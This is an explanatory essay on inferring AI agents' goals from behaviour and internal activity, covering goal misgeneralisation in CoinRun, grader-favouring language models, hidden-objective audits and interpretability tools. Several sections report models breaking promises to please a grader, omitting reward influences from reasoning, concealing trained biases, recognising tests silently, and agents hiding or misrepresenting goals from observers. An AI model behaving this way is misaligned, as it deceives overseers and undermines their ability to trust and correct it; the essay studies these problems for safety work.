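An observer who only wants to predict the agent can use any goal that predicts its actions, as long as the agent stays in situations like those where the goal was inferred. Mistaking the lamp for the wall does no harm if both always recommend the same actions. In the longer corridor they don't, and an observer waiting at the lamp would see the robot go past. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

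### Separating goals from mistakes

Every row of the corridor table except the last assumes that the robot is good at achieving its goal. If it might be bad at this, the ambiguity is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward R combined with a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy, and it includes any biases and errors the agent has. An observer sees only the policy, p(R).

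They prove that any reward fits any policy if paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore its reward and always produce the observed policy. They also give three explanations that fit every possible agent. Applied to the corridor, they are:

- The robot has no preferences and goes right regardless.
- The robot gets a point for each action that it in fact takes, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
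- The robot loses a point for each action that it in fact takes, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Watching the robot on more maps doesn't eliminate any of these, because each can be rebuilt to fit whatever the robot does there. This makes the problem harder than choosing between the lamp and the wall.

Choosing the simplest explanation probably wouldn't identify the agent's real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the policy has to contain enough information to produce it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three explanations above add only a few lines to that program, so they are among the shortest. A realistic account of an agent's preferences and biases would probably be longer. It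 also has an opposite of nearly the same length, in which both the agent's preferences and its way of planning are reversed.

This part of the result is less formal than the proof about planners, because program length depends on the programming language and someone could design a language that favours the sensible answer. But it is hard to avoid the paper's conclusion that an observer needs assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. The paper notes that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

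Legible planning already makes such an assumption. It treats the agent as Boltzmann-rational, which fixes the planner in advance and leaves only the milder ambiguities of the corridor. This is reasonable for a robot that runs a planner someone wrote, but for a trained network it is a guess about how the network fails as well as what it pursues.

### Two goals that training couldn't separate

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. Collecting the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided obstacles competently, but it usually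 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one case, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same actions during training. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially gave each goal a probability of 0.50 would not have changed those probabilities, however many training levels they watched. No legible planner could have changed that without using levels outside the training set.

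Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 with the coin in random places. They also tested a program that only moved or jumped to the right, and two versions of an agent trained with their method, ACE.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
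| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than the program that never looked for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that avoiding monsters and obstacles explains the difference.

The table also shows that a single result is weak evidence of an agent's goal when one goal often lies on the way to another. Suppose an agent that wants the coin gets it in 71.70% of levels, and one that only wants to go right gets it in 55.50%. Seeing an agent collect the coin would then raise an observer's probability that it wants the coin only from 0.50 to 0.56. The agent's route can be much stronger evidence. In one level, the ordinary agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind the agent, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

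ACE comes closer than most methods to producing a goal list. It compared 50 of the new levels with the training levels and produced two rewards that both fit the training data, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then looked at a picture of success under each reward and picked one of the two. A legible planner could use the two rewards as candidate goals. However, the method doesn't identify what the original agent was pursuing. The person chose the goal the agent should have, and the researchers then retrained the agent to pursue it.

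Even "go to the right-hand end" was too simple a description. Langosco and colleagues' agent had two trained networks, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave the highest values to positions near the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it, but it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

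The agent was thus trained with a reward for the coin, but its critic assigned high value to the wall and its actor moved right. The critic looks the most like a readable objective of the three, but a legible planner that used it would have had the wrong goal.

Better training levels can prevent much of this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find them anywhere in new levels. Such levels also help an observer, because the two goals lead to different actions in them. But the designer has to think of the alternative goal before designing levels that distinguish it from the intended one. In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and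 then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, although nothing in the training reward determined whether it should follow colour or shape.

### Scoring goals by how well they predict

Several researchers have tried to measure whether a system pursues a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to something is justified when it helps to predict what that thing will do. For each possible goal, they find the Boltzmann-like policy that best predicts the agent, and compare it with guessing at random:

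Score = highest average, over all values of β, of Σ [log π_β(action | state) − log(1 / number of actions)]

In their example, a mouse stands between two places and cheese appears at one of them. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of this prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

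This measure supplies more of what a legible planner needs than any other measure here. It ranks the candidate goals, fits β from data, and in the process produces the behaviour expected under each goal. Because it fits β, rescaling the reward does not change the score.

It is less decisive about which goal is the true one. Suppose a robot on the grid always takes its first step west, and an observer scores this step alone by how close it brings the robot to each goal. A scores 0.69, because an efficient robot bound for A would go west or north. B also scores 0.69, because a robot trying to get away from B would go west or south. MacDermott and colleagues count avoiding a goal as being as goal-directed as pursuing it, though they note that adding a sign to the score would separate the two. C scores highest, at 1.39, because west is the only efficient first step towards it. Later steps could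 correct this ranking.

The best-predicting goal can also be narrower than the one used in training. MacDermott and colleagues gave an agent equal rewards for reaching any square in one row, and the optimal agent always went to the nearest ones. A reward for just those squares predicted its behavior better than the real reward did. They acknowledge that the score applies only to the situations where someone measures it, so it couldn't have distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level in the original CoinRun training. The score also depends on which features of the world the researcher includes, requires running other policies in the agent's environment, and may be too slow to compute for large problems.

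Other measures test whether a system has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues distinguish "agents", which pursue a goal, from "devices", which follow a fixed policy without one. In a small grid, they treated every accessible square as a possible goal. A policy that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and acted randomly elsewhere. The device category could serve as the "none of these" option that a legible planner's goal list usually lacks, but the researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly compares how likely a policy would be under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. The ratio of these likelihoods could indicate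 whether a legibility method makes sense for an agent, but it doesn't identify a goal for the agent to signal.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Legibility can tolerate some subjectivity, since it has always depended on an observer's expectations, but it still needs a fact about the agent to communicate. If two reasonable observers could attribute different goals to the same network, the designer has to decide which attribution the network should make easier. As of September 2026, *Math for AI safety* still treats a precise and measurable definition of an AI system's goals as an open problem for mathematicians.

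### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

Researchers can change what a model believes about two goals instead of waiting for a situation that separates them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues used this approach to test whether language models try to get high scores from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims for high scores behaves exactly like one that aims to help users, so the two goals are as hard to separate as the coin and the end of the level.

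The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. These might describe a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

Grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the users don't − rate of f when the users prefer f and the grader doesn't

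A large positive gap means that the model favours the grader. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model might recognise a test if a preference were stated in the prompt. They gave two parties conflicting preferences because a simpler version, with documents describing only one party's preference, had failed. In that version, models assumed that whoever they normally served would share the preference.

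To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developer. The largest gaps mostly favoured the party each model was trained to please, although the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader in three of the four evaluations. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests also showed larger grader gaps than the original models. For one of them, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

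The main experiments used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On coding style, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties changed little. The researchers then set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task. In each condition, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

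| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. But the evidence comes from one training run, and mostly from short coding tasks. The documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

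A legibility method could use the two copies to see how the model behaves when an act serves the grader and when it serves someone else. This approximates the expected behaviour under each alternative, which a single trained network doesn't provide. The experiments also give a reason to prefer one candidate goal over another, but they can only compare parties the researchers thought to include. Højmark and colleagues note that something they left out, such as OpenAI's written specification for its models' behaviour, might influence the model more than the grader does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself, so a list of "please the grader" and "please the user" could easily omit the true goal.

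Legible planning usually takes for granted that the observer knows the agent's relevant beliefs. In these results, an observer who sees the late version break a promise can't tell from that alone whether it is serving a grader or a developer, because either might want the task finished. The observer would also have to know what the model believes each of them wants. A step on the grid can be evidence about the goal alone because the observer and the robot agree about where the goals are, but a language model's action may be evidence about its goal, its beliefs or both.

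## Other ways to make an AI agent's intentions observable

A legible agent reveals its goal through its actions. An agent could also state its goal, and researchers can try to infer the goal from the activity inside a neural network. Neither alternative requires a planner to work out how the agent would behave under every candidate goal, but each has other requirements.

| | Acting legibly | Stating the goal | Reading internal activity |
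|---|---|---|---|
| Goal list | The goals that the planner compares | Anything the available messages can describe | Anything the decoding tool can express |
| Observer model | How the observer expects an agent with each goal to behave | How the reader understands a statement and how far they trust it | A trained decoder and an estimate of how often it is right |
| True goal | The designer supplies it | The agent has to know it | The tool has to find it |
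| What remains assumed | The agent is trying to reveal its goal | The statement is honest and complete | The network represents its goal where the tool looks |

### When a message is cheaper than a detour

Miura and Zilberstein's 2024 planner chooses a message along with each move, and the observer learns from both. A message doesn't affect where the agent goes, but sending it may carry a penalty.

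The modelled observer expects a true message with probability α (0.4 in the experiments), a false one with probability ε (0.1), and silence otherwise. If the robot on the two-goal grid can send "A" or "B", sending "A" raises the observer's belief in A from 0.50 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.80. A step west alone raises it to 0.88, and doing both raises it to 0.97.

The robot doesn't need the message here, because the step west is already on a shortest route. A message is more useful when movement can't separate the goals. If the only candidates are A and D, which is one cell farther west, an observer who compares path costs will never think A more likely than D before the robot stops. A detour would add at least two steps without helping, while a message immediately raises the belief in A from 0.50 to 0.80. In the maze tests, the penalty for a message was at most 0.25. If the planner gives the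 task and the observer's belief equal weight, the gain in belief outweighs that penalty within a single step.

Messages also help when actions often fail. In a recycling task, a robot arm sorts food waste, nappies and water bottles, and the observer doesn't know whether the robot has learned the right bin for nappies and bottles. The arm puts an item in the intended bin only 30% to 80% of the time, depending on the problem. When a bottle lands in the wrong bin, the observer can't tell whether the arm missed or the robot has learned the wrong bin, unless the robot names the bin it is aiming for.

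A message can describe a property of the goal instead of naming it. In one example, a maze has five goals that differ in colour and shape, and the agent's first moves fit three of them equally well. The agent then sends "green", which counts against one of the three, and "square", which counts against another. Ten yes-or-no properties like these could distinguish 1,024 goals, although the planner would still have to update the modelled belief in each goal.

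Miura and Zilberstein explain that the agent delays "green" because a fourth goal is also green, and the agent's movements will soon make that goal unlikely. This doesn't fully explain the delay. With the rates above, sending "green" at the start would already raise the belief in the true goal from 0.20 to 0.29, and Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whether the message comes before or after the movements. Waiting helps only if the message carries a smaller penalty later, for example through discounting, or might turn out to be unnecessary.

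All of this depends on the observer's trust, because an observer who thinks true and false messages are equally common learns nothing from either. The model also treats repeated messages as independent evidence, so sending "A" three times raises the belief in A to 0.98, although few people would find the third message as informative as the first. Like β, the rates α and ε are guesses about a person, and Miura and Zilberstein leave user studies for later.

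### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model can write whole sentences, so nobody has to choose a set of messages for it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a monitoring program can search that reasoning for signs of what the model is trying to do. Earlier work on legible language models trained them to write solutions that a weaker checker could follow, which helps someone verify an answer but doesn't show why the model gave it.

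Written reasoning can be much more informative than the action alone. In Højmark and colleagues' odd-number example, o3's answer of 4 could have been a careless mistake, but its reasoning mentioned the grader.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ran a similar test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Without a note about rewards, the model always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. With a note that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even one, and it never mentioned the reward. Only the note had changed, so it must have caused the switch, but someone reading the response would have had only the number to go on. The researchers call the model's behaviour on this prompt brittle, so the test is better evidence that such omissions happen than of how often they happen.

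Training can make models more forthcoming. Before reinforcement learning, Miles Turpin and colleagues taught models to acknowledge in their reasoning when they were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), this reduced undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%. With two comparison methods, models acknowledged reward hacking in only 11% and 1% of cases.

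At these rates, the absence of an admission is weak evidence that a model isn't exploiting its reward. Suppose a reader starts with a 0.50 probability that the model is exploiting it. If an exploiting model admits it 11% of the time and an innocent one never does, an admission would prove exploitation, but reasoning without one lowers the probability only to 0.47. Training a model to admit what influences it makes a missing admission more informative, but someone has to choose which influences it should learn to admit, which brings back some of the difficulty of writing a goal list.

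Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor more when the model needs to write that reasoning to solve the task. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that monitoring remains effective on tasks that require multi-step reasoning the model can't easily do without writing it out. Newer models can solve more problems without written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

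### Translating internal activity into text

A model's internal activity may contain information that its words leave out. The probes in the previous section could detect only what researchers had trained them to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that would describe whatever the activity contained, without anyone first choosing what to look for.

Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two networks made from copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation, which is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text, and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training rewards the first network for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and teaches the second to reconstruct more accurately. The researchers measure success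 as

Variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation every time, and a score of 1 is perfect. The networks started at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8, so even the finished tool loses at least a fifth of the variation, which may include the agent's goal.

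Descriptions can score well without being true or even readable, because the two networks could in principle invent a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both networks on ordinary summaries of text and penalised large departures from that starting point. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

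The odd-number test gives better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activity that mentioned a reward for even numbers. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activity at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. In another test, they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and the model's poem changed accordingly about half the time. These results are stronger evidence of a causal link than those of Arghal and colleagues, who found no useful effect when they replaced activity in a single layer.

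#### Suspicions that a model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests as tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, observers learn little from the test about how it would behave elsewhere. For each response, they translated the activity at 50 random points and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation.

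By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on a standard set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in real conversations.

Nobody can directly check what a model believes about its situation, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried. Shifting the model's activity towards a pattern associated with being tested raised the measure, and shifting it the other way lowered the measure.

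These checks support comparisons between tests, but not the percentages themselves. Translating 100 points instead of 50 would give a higher percentage for the same responses. The tool can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected awareness less often than the model wrote about being tested. The 50 points rarely fell on the sentence that mentioned testing, and even the activity right beside such a sentence often produced descriptions with no sign of awareness.

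A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test. But the question may prompt the model to notice clues it had overlooked while answering, and the method works only if the model answers honestly. The translation tool receives one activation at a time rather than the whole conversation, so it has less opportunity to infer something new.

#### Wrong descriptions and the cost of reading

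The descriptions often contain false details. In the rhyme test, one referred to someone "wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the prompt. Broad themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring points are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these patterns in claims about the text, which anyone can check. They don't know whether the same patterns hold for claims about a model's goals.

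The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens (short pieces of text) for every activation it translates. Anthropic considers it impractical for every part of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. Unlike with legible planning, though, the compute needed depends on how much activity the researchers want to read, not on how many goals the agent might have.

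Researchers can save effort by deciding in advance what to look for. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking fast enough for real-time use. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that uses one fixed calculation per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. *LatentQA* trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about a model's activations. Asking a question focuses the search, but it can also lead the decoder towards a particular answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained decoders of this kind, rewording the questions changed the scores by up to 10%, and the decoders sometimes made up explanations and stated them confidently.

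By December 2026, Anthropic was basing production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while this kind of translation is proving tractable. The interpretability team has therefore shifted towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. It doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

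### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers usually can't check a claim about a model's goal because they don't know what the goal actually is. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a particular hidden objective and then test whether an auditor can find it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It was first trained on invented documents about a research paper that listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. The resulting habits would look unrelated to an outsider, but they all served the single objective of doing what the model believed reward models would score highly.

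The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model and, depending on the experiment, use the translation tool, other interpretability tools or a search of the training data. To win, it had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

Anthropic reports that auditors with the translation tool won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had implanted the objective. Auditors without the tool won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found a description of the model's activity that mentioned known reward-model biases.

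This is a clear improvement, but a single audit would still usually miss the objective. If audits of this model succeed independently, the probability that at least one of ten finds the objective is about 72% to 80%. Someone would then have to recognise the correct report among eight or nine mistaken ones, which is easy only if its evidence can be checked.

The grading may also make the gain look slightly larger than it is. The researchers changed an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model as well as from training data. That is reasonable, since they were testing whether such evidence works, but it means the results aren't directly comparable with those of earlier audits.

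The tool's descriptions also depended on where in the network it read. Near the middle, they referred to reward models and sometimes named the invented study. Two-thirds of the way through, they often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them, so an auditor who looked only there might have concluded that the model simply liked chocolate.

The hidden objective was easier to describe than many would be, because the researchers had taught it to the model through documents that explained it in words, and the translation tool began as a copy of that model. A network might contain no such description of an objective it learned from rewards alone, like running to the end of a CoinRun level. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. When auditors could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents,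 a plain text search did well and the tool added nothing.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a model that has had extra training with the same neuron in the original model. This helps an auditor find hidden behaviours that the extra training introduced. The comparison narrows the search without a list of goals, but it requires a copy of the original model and can't reveal an objective that both versions share.

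### When the agent isn't cooperating

Legible planning assumes that the agent, or whoever trained it, wants the observer to know its goal. The same mathematics works equally well for hiding the goal. For example, the information reward of Strouse and colleagues trains an agent to do this when λ is negative.

On Strouse and colleagues' small grid, with one goal in each top corner, the agent hiding its goal went straight up as far as it could before turning, which was still a shortest route. In their game with keys and doors, the agent could take a key that opened only the correct door, which revealed its goal, or walk farther to a master key that opened both. When they rewarded it for hiding its goal, it learned to use the master key in about half of the training runs. A second agent that had to infer the goal then reached the door before the first agent or at the same time in far fewer than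 half of the episodes, compared with nearly all when the first agent wasn't hiding its goal.

An agent can also mislead an observer. In half of Miura and Zilberstein's maze problems, the planner earned rewards for keeping the observer uncertain, using the same moves and messages. On the two-goal grid, a robot that steps west while sending "B" leaves the observer's belief in A at 0.65 instead of 0.88. The modelled observer can't detect this deception because it assumes that false messages occur at a fixed rate, not that the robot might choose them for their effect.

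Suppose an observer thinks the robot is deceptive with probability q. An honest robot's first step is always west for goal A and east for goal B, while a deceptive robot does the opposite. If the two goals are equally likely, the observer's belief in A after a step west is 1 − q, or 0.8 when q is 0.2. More steps west don't raise that belief until a deceptive robot would have to turn back. However clear the signal is, the observer can't trust it more than they trust the way the policy was produced. Researchers have found language models that hide rule-breaking from their overseers, so it isn't safe to assume that every agent is cooperative.

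#### Signals that are costly to fake

One reply is that some signals are hard for a dishonest agent to copy. Taking two steps west doesn't lengthen the trip for a robot going to A, but it adds four steps for a robot going to B. If deceiving the observer is worth less to the B-bound robot than avoiding those four steps, it has no reason to go west, so the observer can rely on the signal even if the robot might be dishonest.

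This protection has a limit that the robot can't raise by continuing to signal. After two steps west, the B-bound robot can walk three steps north without lengthening its route further, because it needs to go north anyway. It is then directly below A, and an observer who trusts it gives A a probability above 0.99. The deception has added only four steps in total, so it is worthwhile for any robot that gains more from it than it loses by taking those steps. Some pairs of goals have no protection at all. For example, A lies on a shortest route to D, so a robot bound for D can pass for one bound for A without taking any extra steps.

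An agent's statements about its goal offer even less protection, because a language model can write a false statement as easily as a true one. Penalizing messages doesn't solve this if the penalty is the same for true and false ones. The penalty has to fall more heavily on an agent that is lying, as the wasted steps do on the grid.

#### Checks that don't depend on the agent

An observer can also get assurance from a source the agent doesn't control. For a policy trained with an information reward, the simplest way is to check the training code to see whether λ is positive. If the designer wants to mislead, someone else has to do the checking.

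An agent's internal activity provides partly independent evidence of its intentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their tool's reports might be honest even when the model's own wouldn't be, because the tool is trained to capture the activation, not to give a good impression. But the tool starts as a copy of the model, so its independence comes only from what it learns afterwards.

The more convincing cases are supported by evidence from outside the tool. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples in the data.

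In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the calculator's result. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported the same explanation. Without the descriptions, an observer might have assumed from the correct answer that the model had reported the calculator's result.

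How much a check adds depends on how often it catches a dishonest agent. The observer who thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is deceptive has a belief in A of 0.80 after a step west. If the robot passes a check that catches 15% of deceptive robots, that belief rises to 0.82. Audits that used the translation tool without access to the training data succeeded at about that 15% rate. If the check catches 90% of deceptive robots, the belief rises to 0.98. Both results assume that the check never accuses an honest robot.
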